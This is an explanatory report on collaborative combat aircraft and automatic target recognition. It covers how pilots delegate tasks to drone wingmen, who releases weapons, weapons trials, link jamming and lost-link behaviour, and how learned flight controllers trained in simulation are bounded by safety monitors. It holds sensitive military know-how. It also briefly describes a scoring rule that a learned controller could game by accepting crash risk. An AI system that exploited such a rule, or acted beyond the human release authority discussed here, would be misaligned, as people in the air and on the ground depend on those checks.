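# Manned-unmanned teaming and automatic target recognition: how they work and how far they can be assured

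## What the two missions are and why they came early

In manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T), crewed and uncrewed vehicles work on one mission, and a human in the team directs the uncrewed ones. Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data, such as a radar image, and assigns them to classes, such as "tank" or "truck". Research on both began long before the current AI boom, and both are among the first combat missions that armed forces have given to AI. The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fight alongside its crewed fighters, and calls them collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). An older and more popular name is "loyal wingman".

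An invented mission shows how the two fit together. A fighter pilot needs to know what is in a valley ahead but would rather not fly over it, so the pilot sends an uncrewed jet. As the jet crosses the valley, its radar scans the ground, and software on board picks out one object and labels it a tank. The jet sends the label and a picture back to the pilot, and someone then has to decide whether to attack.

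Mehta and Marrow (2026) report in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* that the first CCAs are for air superiority, which means fighting other aircraft. A ground vehicle is still the better example, because the classic recognition experiments used ground vehicles and recognizing aircraft involves much the same steps.

### From search to attack

| Step | What happens in the example | Who does it |
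|---|---|---|
| Search | The jet flies over the valley and points its sensor at the ground | Software, once the pilot has set the area |
| Detect | Something in the image stands out from its surroundings | Software |
| Classify | The object gets a label, "tank", and a score | Software |
| Track | The jet keeps the object's position up to date | Software |
| Decide | Someone judges whether to use a weapon against this particular object | Human |
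| Engage | The human orders release and the jet carries out the order | Human order, software execution |
| Assess | The jet takes new images and someone judges what the weapon hit | Both |

The US Air Force leaves the fifth row, the engagement decision, to a human. Its 2026 announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and reserves the release of any weapon to a human operator. Penney, Olsen and Deptula (2022), in *Beyond Pixie Dust*, a report from an airpower think tank that favours these aircraft, describe the same arrangement from the pilot's perspective. The uncrewed jet flies, manoeuvres and manages its sensors without close control, while the human flight lead watches, steps in when necessary, and must consent before any weapon leaves the aircraft. This is supervised autonomy, in which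 the machine carries out tasks by itself while a human assigns them, watches and can intervene.

Two sets of software do the machine's share of the work. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely, and mission autonomy decides how to carry out a task, including where to point the radar and how to interpret the echoes. Target recognition is part of mission autonomy.

### How a classifier learns, and what its score means

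An ordinary autopilot follows rules that people wrote. Penney and colleagues call this automation and contrast it with machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from data, which makes that behaviour more adaptable and harder to predict. Most current target recognition uses machine learning.

To build software that tells tanks from trucks, engineers gather a large set of images, and people who know what each image shows label it. The classifier is a long formula that turns an image into one number for each class, using adjustable numbers called parameters. At first its answers are worthless. A training program compares each answer with the label, works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, makes those changes and moves on to the next images. After many rounds the answers mostly match the labels. Dudgeon and Lacoss described this procedure in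 *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* in 1993. They also described its weakness, which is that performance on new data depends on how accurate the training labels are and how well the training images represent what the sensor will later record. Historically, according to Draper's *Finding Novel Targets on the Fly*, adding a new type of target meant collecting more data, training again and deploying a new model.

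Engineers therefore test a classifier on labelled images that played no part in its training. In an early experiment, reported in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993) tuned a radar system on 177 uncamouflaged vehicles until it found every one. They then ran it with the same settings on 162 vehicles under radar camouflage, and it found 70%. It correctly identified the type of 85% of those it found, or about 60% of all the camouflaged vehicles. The perfect score on the first group is weak evidence of how well the system works, because the team chose the settings to produce it.

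A test also has to measure the false alarm rate, which is the share of non-targets that the system labels as targets. In the same experiment, 14% of the harmless objects that reached the final stage were labelled as armoured personnel carriers.

Each label comes with a confidence score. The 1993 system calculated a match score by comparing each candidate object with stored reference images of three vehicle types, 72 images per type from different angles. It treated anything that scored below 0.7 as clutter, meaning real things in the scene that are not targets. A match score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of being right. Modern neural networks usually give a set of numbers that add up to one, say 0.91 for tank, 0.06 for truck and 0.03 for clutter. These look much more like probabilities, but only measurement can show whether they behave that way. The scores are well calibrated if a tester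 collects a thousand answers with scores near 0.9 and about 900 prove correct. If only 700 prove correct, a pilot who reads "90%" on a display will underestimate the risk of error.

Three more terms concern the evidence for a whole system. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, for example by testing whether the software finds the required nine out of ten tanks in open country. Validation means checking that the specification fits the real task. If the valley holds farm machinery that the specification omits, the software can pass every test and still be wrong for the job. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its stated operating conditions. These conditions are the sensor angles, terrain, weather, target types and enemy behaviour for which its makers vouch.

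Some parts of the example are much easier to assure than others. A simple program can check the limit "stay above 300 metres" against an altimeter many times a second during the flight. No instrument on board can check the statement "that object is a tank" in the same way. The jet can take another look or switch to another sensor, but either gives only another estimate of what the object is.

### Where the two ideas came from

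Air forces flew uncrewed aircraft long before they thought of pairing them with fighters. Penney and colleagues describe remotely piloted B-17 bombers that collected samples from nuclear test clouds in the 1950s, and Firebee drones that flew fixed reconnaissance courses on a rudimentary autopilot during the Vietnam War. The loyal wingman idea dates from the early 2000s and had entered official planning by May 2009, in the U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009). According to the summary in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009), the service expected drones to fly as wingmen through dense air defences, with one pilot perhaps controlling several. It also expected them to use air-to-air and air-to-ground weapons autonomously, among other tasks. The declared policy for CCAs is stricter about autonomous weapons use.

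A later Air Force plan, for small drones, returned attack decisions to a human. It included wingmen that would serve as "weapons mules" for crewed aircraft. An Air Force colonel explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved* that one pilot would take charge of a largely autonomous fleet, while a human still made the decisions on airstrikes. Prototypes followed in 2021, when the Air Force flew its Skyborg autonomy software on two types of drone and Boeing flew the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a wingman developed in Australia. China showed four designs at a parade in Beijing in September 2025.

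Recognition research is older. Engineers were already trying to get computers to pick out targets in infrared images in the 1970s, and Honeywell's *Augmented Target Screener/FLIR System*, a 1976 report for the Air Force, records one such attempt. By 1986 the field was large enough for Bhanu's *Automatic Target Recognition* to survey its methods and the problems of evaluating them. Recognition in radar images took longer to develop. The most important sensor here is synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image by combining echoes received along the sensor's path and works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) credits Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the first complete recognition system for such images.

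This was the 1993 system that Novak and colleagues tested against camouflage. Its three stages ran from quick, crude checks to slow, careful ones. Over five square kilometres of ground without targets, the first stage raised about 30 false alarms per square kilometre, the second cut that to 3 and the third to 0.3. At that final rate, a jet searching 1,000 square kilometres would bring back about 300 false alarms.

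Field performance disappointed for years afterwards. In a study of how to get recognition software to combat units sooner, the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board judged that earlier fielded systems had narrow applications and were not robust enough for stationary and mobile targets. Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, still judged the available performance largely deficient against military requirements, mainly because targets are hard to acquire in realistic environments. The mission's early start therefore does not mean it was easy. Neural networks became the dominant method only in the 2010s.

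Weapons that select their own targets go back further still. Acoustic homing torpedoes steered towards the noise of ships in 1943, and since 1980 the US Navy has had a gun, the Phalanx, that can detect, track and fire on incoming missiles by itself. Engineers wrote the rules for both, in effect "steer for the noise" and "shoot at what is fast and closing", rather than having the weapons learn from examples. Such rules work well where few harmless things fit them. No rule that simple distinguishes a tank from tractors and lorries, which is why developers of target recognition on land turned to learning from data.

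### Why these missions came first

The Air Force wants more aircraft. *USAF Needs ‘1,509 Combat-Ready Jets’ by 2035* (Gray, 2026) describes a report the service sent to Congress in October 2026, which set a target for the fighter force well above present numbers. Crewed fighters are an expensive way to reach that target. Mehta and Marrow put the price of a recent F-35A at around $82.5 million and that of a CCA below $30 million, based on the Air Force's target of a third of the F-35A's price.

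Uncrewed jets can add numbers to a force cheaply only if they are autonomous enough to do most of their flying without a crew on the ground. Keeping one of today's remotely piloted drones on patrol around the clock takes roughly 200 people, by Penney and colleagues' count, and a long-range data link that an enemy can jam. A drone that loses its link may fly triangles until its fuel runs low and then go home. How much uncrewed jets would save is uncertain, and even Penney and colleagues, who want the aircraft, call the cost advantage "perceived".

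Recognition software addresses a different shortage, human attention. At the one-foot resolution of the 1993 experiments, a square kilometre of radar imagery contains nearly 11 million cells, and a tank fills two or three hundred of them. Dudgeon and Lacoss noted that this is why the first pass over the data, which searches for anything worth a closer look, often takes the most computing power. They also hoped to reduce the pilot's workload. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, by Novak, Owirka and colleagues, presented Lincoln Laboratory's next system, which was intended for use alongside image analysts and long-range surveillance drones such as Global Hawk. Teaming makes the shortage worse and so creates demand for recognition software, because a pilot who flies one aircraft and directs several others cannot also study the radar picture from each.

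Both missions also allow software to do much of the work while a person still releases the weapon. Army laboratories long pursued a modest version of this, called aided target recognition, in which the software marks an object and a human confirms it. That made imperfect software usable, since a wrong label leads to a second look and perhaps some delay. The arrangement protects people on the ground only as far as the human can tell a wrong label from a right one, and a pilot who sees only the radar image the software used and the word "tank" may have little basis for judging the label.

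### The fleet on order

In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for two aircraft, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives the aim as more than 150 combat-capable CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. The Air Force bought the mission autonomy software separately. Six companies hold contracts for it, and three (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are competing to be the main supplier for the first batch, with a choice due by summer 2027. Aircraft were coming off the production lines in September 2026, before the Air Force had chosen that supplier.

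That month the Secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, announced a faster schedule that would put at least 500 CCAs in service by 2032, flying many of the missions that crewed fighters fly now (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, calls this a step up from the service's recent plans. For 2027 the Air Force requested $996.5 million to begin buying, enough for about 33 aircraft at $30 million apiece. At that price, 500 would cost about $15 billion.

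## How a pilot assigns tasks to an uncrewed aircraft

A fighter pilot directs an uncrewed jet by giving it a task, such as scanning a valley, rather than by flying it. The order travels from a cockpit display over a data link to the jet's mission autonomy software, which plans how to do the task. The flight autonomy software then flies the jet according to that plan. The jet sends progress reports back over the same link.

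### One order, from the cockpit and back

A pilot assigns a task on a screen. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet drone that General Atomics flies as a stand-in for the newer CCAs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls 'CCA Surrogate' Drone from Cockpit*. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports that the tablet worked with GRACE, a new addition to the fighter that lets it run outside software. In the valley mission, the pilot would select a jet, select "scan" and draw a box on a map. A pilot busy with flying may select the wrong jet, draw the box around the next valley, or trust a displayed position that is ten seconds old. Software can reject an order that lacks an area, but it cannot detect that a complete order names the wrong area.

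Next, the display software turns the pilot's choices into a message that the jet's software can read. The US government publishes a format for such messages, which Open Arsenal's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) describes as a common set of definitions for mission-level commands between machines from different manufacturers. A radio then sends the message. The October 2025 flight used a tactical data link between the two aircraft. In a later trial, an F-35 reached an MQ-20 through satellites in low orbit (ESD, 2026).

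A hill or a jammer can block the pilot's order to the uncrewed aircraft. A delayed order can do more harm than a lost one, because it may arrive after the situation has changed. The usual protections are an acknowledgement, which proves only that the order arrived, and an expiry time, such as "start by 14:05 or not at all".

Mission autonomy software has to fill in whatever the pilot left out. "Scan this valley" doesn't specify a route, an altitude, a radar angle or what the jet should do if an enemy radar switches on. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force unit that develops tactics for these aircraft, calls this software "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. The software plans from a map, a fuel reading and a list of known threats, any of which may be wrong. If the fuel will not last, it should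 reject the task and report why. A plan that follows the wording of the order but defeats its purpose is harder to catch. For example, the jet might scan the whole valley by flying along the ridge with its radar on, which would warn the defenders that an attack is coming.

Flight autonomy turns the plan into headings, speeds and movements of the control surfaces many times a second. If the plan calls for a tighter turn than the airframe can bear, the flight software has to reject it and the mission software has to plan again. The two programs can also interpret the same number differently. For example, the mission software might request a height of 900 metres above the ground, but the flight software might read it as 900 metres above sea level. Over a valley floor 700 metres above sea level, the jet would then fly only 200 metres above the ground. If the valley floor were at 1,000 metres,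 the jet would hit the ground unless a separate terrain check prevented it.

Finally, the uncrewed jet reports its position, fuel, progress and whatever its sensors have found. In the F-35 trial, the MQ-20 passed on ADS-B tracks, the positions that airliners and other cooperative aircraft broadcast. Hostile fighters do not broadcast theirs, so the trial showed that the return channel worked but gave little evidence that the MQ-20 could find an enemy. Status messages are also easy to misread, since "task complete" may mean only that the radar swept the whole search area, not that the area is empty. If no message arrives, the pilot cannot tell whether the radio has failed or the jet has been destroyed.

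### Levels of control

NATO ratified STANAG 4586, its standard for sharing control of a drone, in 2002. Defense Update's *STANAG 4586* lists the standard's five levels of interoperability, which define how far one unit can use another unit's drone.

| Level | What the other unit can do | In the valley mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's sensor data indirectly | Headquarters forwards the radar image to the pilot |
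| 2 | Receive the data directly from the drone | The image comes straight to the cockpit |
| 3 | Also control the sensor | The pilot points the radar |
| 4 | Also control the aircraft, except for launch and recovery | The pilot sends the jet into the valley |
| 5 | Also control launch and recovery | The pilot handles take-off and landing too |

An old briefing slide, FAS's *Interoperability Levels*, lists the same levels in shorter form, and each level from the third upwards adds one power to the level below. In a draft of the standard's third edition, NATO assumes that at levels 3 to 5 the controlling unit is not the one responsible for the drone. This fits the wingman idea quite well. A ground crew launches the drone, a fighter pilot takes control of it in the air, and the ground crew takes it back for landing, so the pilot works at level 4.

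How closely a pilot controls an aircraft's functions matters more for teaming than which functions they control, but the levels set out only the latter, so two pilots with level 4 control could do very different work.

A pilot might steer the uncrewed aircraft directly. The link carries every movement of the pilot's stick, and the aircraft banks or climbs in response. This requires an unbroken connection with almost no delay, because an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second travels 250 metres during a one-second delay before a correction takes effect. Nobody can fly a second aircraft this way while also flying a fighter.

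With waypoint control, the pilot sends a list of points with altitudes and speeds, and an autopilot flies from one to the next. The aircraft can keep flying its route through short gaps in the link. But the pilot still does the tactical thinking and must send a new list for each new threat. A pilot with four jets, each needing a new route every two minutes, would have to produce one every 30 seconds.

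In task-level delegation, the uncrewed aircraft also plans its own routes. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* describes a US Navy test of this method in December 2025. A virtual F/A-18 ordered two real BQM-177A target drones, flown by Shield AI's Hivemind software, to defend assigned patrol areas. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter, the drones responded based on that standing order. Most trials with crewed fighters have mixed the methods. In February 2026, for example, an F-22 pilot adjusted an MQ-20's waypoints and also ordered it to fly a combat air patrol, which is closer to a task.

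Delegation reduces radio traffic and demands less of the pilot's attention, but it makes the jet's movements harder to predict. A pilot who has set waypoints knows where the jet will be in a minute, while one who has ordered it to defend an area knows only roughly, which matters when both aircraft are in the same airspace. Delegated tasks are also harder to test. A tester can check a waypoint order by measuring how far the jet passed from the point, but an order to defend an area has many acceptable outcomes and many bad ones, and which of them occurs depends partly on what the enemy does.

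### Mission software sold separately

The U.S. Air Force wants to be able to replace the software that interprets these tasks without replacing the aircraft, so it divides the work between companies, as its *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) describes. The aircraft maker builds the vehicle and its flight autonomy. A mission autonomy provider, which may be a different company, writes the tactical software, and the aircraft maker installs it. Both follow the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned specification that defines the parts and how they exchange information. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a consortium that includes the Air Force developed A-GRA and produced a software kit for the mission autonomy companies.

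The commercial motive is to avoid depending on one supplier for the life of the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* records that the first tests paired Collins Aerospace's software with the General Atomics jet and Shield AI's with Anduril's. The pairings are not permanent. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* reports the results so far, including a flight in which Anduril's YFQ-44A started under Shield AI's Hivemind and switched in mid-air to Anduril's own Lattice software. In another, a General Atomics YFQ-42A with the Collins software carried out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours.

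The separation changes what engineers have to test after an update. Normally, a change to the software that keeps an aircraft in the air means reassessing its airworthiness, or whether it is still safe to fly. If a firm boundary separates the mission software from the flight software, the earlier assessment should still hold after a mission software update. In *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, the U.S. Air Force promises updates "without impacting airworthiness". The 2025 slides make the weaker claim that the architecture "minimizes" such effects.

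Mission software chooses where the jet goes and how hard it manoeuvres, so a series of requests that are each within limits can still burn too much fuel or bring two jets close together. The flight software can enforce those limits only if it can cope with every request the mission software might send, including absurd ones. Testing this is demanding, but engineers can do it without knowing which company's mission software will send the requests, and they need not repeat the test for every new version of that software.

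No such shortcut exists for the mission software's behaviour. How well a jet defends an area depends on its turning circle, fuel and radar as well as on the program, so a result from one aircraft does not necessarily hold for the other. Two aircraft types and the three companies competing to be the main software supplier make six possible pairings. If each company issued one update a month, there would be 72 new combinations a year. The Air Force will not field all of them, but even a few would be too many for any realistic programme of test flights, and most of the testing would have to be done in simulation.

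Colonel John Dayton, who leads the Air Force group responsible for these architectures, said that swapping one human-machine interface for another used to take four months and now takes under five hours (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). He was describing laboratory work, and the figure measures how quickly engineers can install a component. Learning how the component behaves in combat will take longer. Airworthiness matters for these jets, since a YFQ-42A has already crashed, but an airworthy jet can still fly to the wrong place.

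### Who controlled what in the trials

The F-22 will be the first fighter to direct CCAs in service, though the Air Force is considering several others. During a 2025 training event in Florida, pilots in an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries, which are experimental jet drones (Hodges, *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*). A pilot first controlled an actual CCA from an F-22 in October 2026. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Air Force compared the pilot to a quarterback who gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A. Crewed fighters had flown beside both CCA types that summer without controlling them.

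| Date | Who gave the orders | What carried them out | Interface | Opponents or targets | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E | Two XQ-58As for each fighter | Not named | Training scenario, no targets described | Hodges |
| October 2025 | F-22 pilot in flight | One MQ-20 | Tablet with GRACE | Not described | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| December 2025 | A virtual F/A-18 | Two BQM-177As | Mission planning and pilot interface from CTSI, a contractor | Two simulated aircraft | NAVAIR |
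| February 2026 | F-22 pilot in flight | One MQ-20 | Bashi, a pilot interface from the company Autonodyne | Simulated | The Aviationist |
| May 2026 | F-35 pilot on the ground | One MQ-20 in flight | Tablet with Bashi | Not described | ESD |
| October 2026 | F-22 pilot in flight | One YFQ-44A | Not named | Simulated | D'Urso |

The F-35 in the May 2026 trial was parked, though accounts of it being "paired" with a drone suggest two jets in formation, which makes the trial easy to overrate. Its pilot could give the tablet full attention, and the trial mainly tested the satellite link and the software at each end. The XQ-58A event had the hardest arrangement of the six, with two drones for each crewed fighter, but its published account has the least detail about what the pilots ordered or how well the drones complied.

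In November 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that several CCAs had since flown in formation under Hivemind and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. The drones were also due to join Emerald Flag, their first large-scale exercise, according to *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026). Such an exercise can reveal problems that may not appear when only one pair of aircraft flies, such as crowded radio channels or two controllers sending orders to the same drone. Trevithick's report came out before the drones took part, so it cannot show how they performed.

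In a missile trial in July 2026, a YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, and its Lattice software received a target track, a stream of position reports on one object. An operator then ordered an attack, and the jet fired a live AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. This is Anduril's own account, quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026). The target existed only as data. The operator was not in an F-22, because no F-22 controlled a YFQ-44A until October.

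The General Atomics jet, the YFQ-42A, fired at another digital target in November, this time from an internal weapons bay (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). Both jets had first carried inert missiles while engineers checked each aircraft's handling and its data link to the weapon. The Air Force said the YFQ-42A's inert-missile flights also helped ensure that the aircraft executed operator commands precisely (quoted in Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

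In an earlier test, in December 2025, Australia's air force and Boeing fired an AIM-120 from an MQ-28 Ghost Bat at a real target, a jet-powered drone, and the missile successfully engaged it, Trevithick notes. A Turkish drone, the Kizilelma, had fired at a physical target earlier that month. Firing at a real aircraft tests the missile's seeker and the accuracy of the track it receives, which firing at a digital target cannot do. It does not test whether the launching aircraft can tell an enemy from a friend or an airliner, because everyone on the range knows what the target is before it takes off.

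None of the published accounts of the US missile shots describes an identification problem either. In July the software started with a track that someone or something had already marked as a target. The two F-22 flights of 2026 included mock engagements but no live weapon, so no trial up to October had combined a fighter pilot's orders with a real missile. The accounts of the MQ-20 and XQ-58A flights don't mention jamming. Nearly all the information comes from the Air Force or from companies that sell aircraft and software, and they report successes without saying how many orders failed or had to be repeated.

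The Air Force openly accepts some of this uncertainty. In April 2026 its experimental unit flew the YFQ-44A to work out how to deploy and maintain it in the field, at a stage when normally only test pilots and engineers would have had the aircraft. In the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026), Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages fighter purchases, argued that an 85% solution today is far better than a perfect one that never arrives. That is plainly reasonable for a maintenance procedure, but whether it is reasonable for the release of a weapon depends largely on what the missing 15% contains.

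### Who releases the weapon

When the U.S. Air Force announced the July shot, it promised that CCAs will not fire weapons autonomously and said that a human operator keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the service's most important weapon programmes, said the tests confirmed that a CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

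The two statements are compatible if the parameters are narrow. The pilot picks one track and orders an attack. The software then brings the jet within range, opens the weapons bay if the jet has one, and launches the weapon at the right moment. According to Anduril, the July test ran this way.

The July announcement does not define the parameters, so they could also be wide. A pilot might mark out a block of sky and authorise the jet to fire at anything that enters it from the east in the next ten minutes. A human would have set the terms, but nobody would have judged the particular aircraft that the missile hit. Earlier, in February 2026, officials had emphasised that humans would keep the authority to release weapons throughout developmental testing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*. The July statement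 has no such time limit and is the stronger commitment.

A human cannot literally keep command of an aircraft "at all times" if the enemy can cut the link.

### When the link fails

A drone usually detects a lost link with a timer. The controller's equipment sends short messages at regular intervals, and if none arrives for a set period, the drone switches to a procedure that its crew loaded before take-off. Typically it climbs to improve reception, flies to a chosen point, circles there for a while and then goes home. Some drones follow a similar procedure in which they fly triangles until their fuel runs low.

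A fixed route works well for a reconnaissance drone over ground where nobody is shooting at it. An interruption usually results in some missing video. Because the route is fixed, air traffic controllers and other crews know where the drone will go and can keep clear of it.

For an armed wingman in a battle, the same predictability helps the enemy. An opponent who has watched the procedure once can jam the link, wait near the circling point and shoot. Climbing for better reception makes the jet easier to see on radar. Going home may take it across the path of friendly fighters that are manoeuvring hard, and it leaves the pilot without the jet's missiles when they matter most. If the rule sends every wingman home, one jammer can remove all the uncrewed aircraft from a formation.

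The alternative is to let the software choose according to the situation. A jet might continue a radar scan, move to a place the pilot named earlier, or stay low and try another radio. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) identifies robust on-board decision-making of this sort as a key challenge in making uncrewed aircraft more autonomous. This approach raises the same testing problem as task-level delegation, but the problem is worse here because the pilot cannot see or correct the software's choice.

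The choice is harder when weapons are involved. Suppose a pilot orders an attack and the link drops 20 seconds before launch. If the uncrewed aircraft holds its fire, an enemy can stop its attacks by jamming the link. If it goes ahead, the pilot cannot call off the attack on learning that the target is a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. A time limit on the order is a compromise. If the approval expires after 30 seconds, the aircraft cannot act on a judgement older than that, but the situation can still change within those 30 seconds. Two jets flying towards each other at 300 metres per second each would close by 18 kilometres in that time.

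For a critic of teaming, this dependence on links is the concept's main weakness. The drones are supposed to be most useful against a well-equipped opponent, but such an opponent has jammers, which can affect all the drones at once, whereas a missile destroys only one. Radio transmissions also reveal positions, which matters to a stealthy fighter that would otherwise keep silent.

Defenders of the concept can reply that a wingman's link is much shorter than the links of today's remotely piloted drones. The power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so with equal transmitters and antennas

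signal from pilot ÷ signal from jammer = (distance to jammer ÷ distance to pilot)²

An uncrewed jet 20 kilometres from its pilot and 200 kilometres from a jammer of equal power receives the pilot's signal 100 times more strongly than the jammer's. If its controller were at a ground station 400 kilometres away instead, the jammer's signal would be four times as strong as the controller's. Antennas that concentrate the signal in a narrow beam increase the pilot's advantage. Delegating tasks also helps, because assigning one takes only a few short messages, while steering the jet takes a constant stream.

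The reply holds as long as the uncrewed jet stays close to the pilot, but much of the reason for having a wingman is to send it ahead into places where the pilot would rather not go. When the wingman is 100 kilometres from the pilot and 50 from the jammer, the ratio is one to four, the same as for the distant ground station. Satellites can relay signals beyond the horizon, but they lengthen the path and give an enemy more equipment to attack.

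Jamming looks manageable for flying and searching, since a jet that can plan its own route can spend an hour out of contact and still bring back a useful radar picture. It is a much more serious problem for attacks, because the Air Force's rule requires a human decision, and that decision has to reach the aircraft. As long as the rule stands, a jammed collaborative combat aircraft can at best scout. It may not fire its missiles, except perhaps under an order that arrived before the link went down. An air force that was losing a battle for this reason would be under heavy pressure to approve attacks earlier and more broadly.

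## Learned flight control and the monitors that limit it

An uncrewed jet that has lost its link must still avoid the ground and other aircraft. An ordinary autopilot can manage that, but for violent manoeuvres, such as dogfighting or dodging a missile, developers have turned to controllers that learn to fly by practising in a simulator. These can fly very well, but nobody can predict from their parameters what they will do in every situation. Engineers therefore place a simpler program between the learned controller and the aircraft to block any command that would break a safety limit.

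### How a controller learns to fly

The tank classifier learned from labelled images. Nobody can label the right stick movement for every instant of a dogfight, so a flight controller learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Many times a second, the controller receives numbers that describe the situation, such as its own speed, height and bank angle and the opponent's position. It answers with a command, such as a roll rate and a strength of pull. The simulator works out where the aircraft goes next, and a scoring rule awards or deducts points. The training program then adjusts the controller's parameters so that commands that led to high scores become more likely. What it tries to maximise is usually the average, over many simulated flights, of

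r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where each r is the score at one step and γ is a number slightly below one, which makes later points count for less. If γ is 0.99 and the controller acts ten times a second, a point earned ten seconds from now is worth about 37% of a point earned immediately.

The scoring rule is the only statement of what the designers want, and it is easy to get wrong. Suppose it awards one point for each second behind the opponent and deducts 100 for hitting the ground. A controller that scores well under this rule will accept a one-in-ten risk of crashing for eleven more seconds in a good position. The rule also gives it no incentive to save fuel or keep away from a friendly aircraft.

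An untrained controller of this kind crashes thousands of times as it learns, which is one reason to train it in simulation. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) adds that data from real aircraft are scarce, costly to gather and, in defence, often classified. It also notes that most research on learned combat beyond visual range has covered fights between one aircraft and one opponent. A wingman in a formation has to deal with many more aircraft.

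### Why its behaviour can change in a real aircraft

A learned controller fits the simulator it was trained in, including the simulator's inaccuracies. If the simulated jet rolls slightly faster than the real one, or its sensors report with no delay, the controller comes to depend on that. In a real jet it may turn too late, or correct an error that has already passed and so start to oscillate.

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes several differences between training and flight in tests of an interceptor drone. The controller had trained on position data that arrived 40 to 50 times a second, but in early flights the data arrived only 10 to 20 times a second. A fighter flying at 250 metres per second covers 5 metres between updates at 50 updates a second and 25 metres at 10. In training, each engagement also ended when the interceptor reached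 its target, so the controller had no practice at what to do afterwards. In the air, the drone flew through the target's position and then manoeuvred violently to get it back in view.

Failures in the first flights were hard to diagnose because either the controller or the camera system that located the target could have been at fault. The researchers then replaced the real target with a virtual one, whose position the software already had, and the controller intercepted it. This is fair evidence that the flying skill transferred to the real aircraft, but the test did not show whether the drone could find a target by itself.

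The most common remedy is to vary the simulated aircraft's weight, drag, delays and sensor errors at random from one practice flight to the next, in the hope that the real aircraft falls somewhere within the range. This works only for the differences that someone thought to vary, so randomising the weight would not have prepared the interceptor for the moment after a hit.

### From a simulated dogfight to a real one

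The best-known early success of learned air combat took place entirely in simulation. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight trials to test whether software could win a close-range fight between two F-16s. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) reports that eight companies entered and that the most advanced controllers learned by fighting copies of themselves faster than real time. In the August 2020 final, the winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, won 5-0 against an experienced F-16 pilot who wore a virtual-reality headset.

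The score overstates the program's advantage in a real fight. The simulator gave the program the opponent's exact position and motion at every step, while the pilot had to find the other aircraft by eye in a headset. A real jet has to estimate these from sensors that clouds, jamming and its own wings can block. The program also made repeated head-on gun attacks, which safety rules forbid in pilot training because of the collision risk, and it had no body for g-forces to affect. The trials did show that a learned controller can aim and manoeuvre very precisely when it has perfect information.

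DARPA then moved the work to a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly while a crew on board is ready to take over. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Air Force Research Laboratory) lists Shield AI, which had bought Heron, among the programme's partners. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. In May 2024 it carried the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, while its software pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

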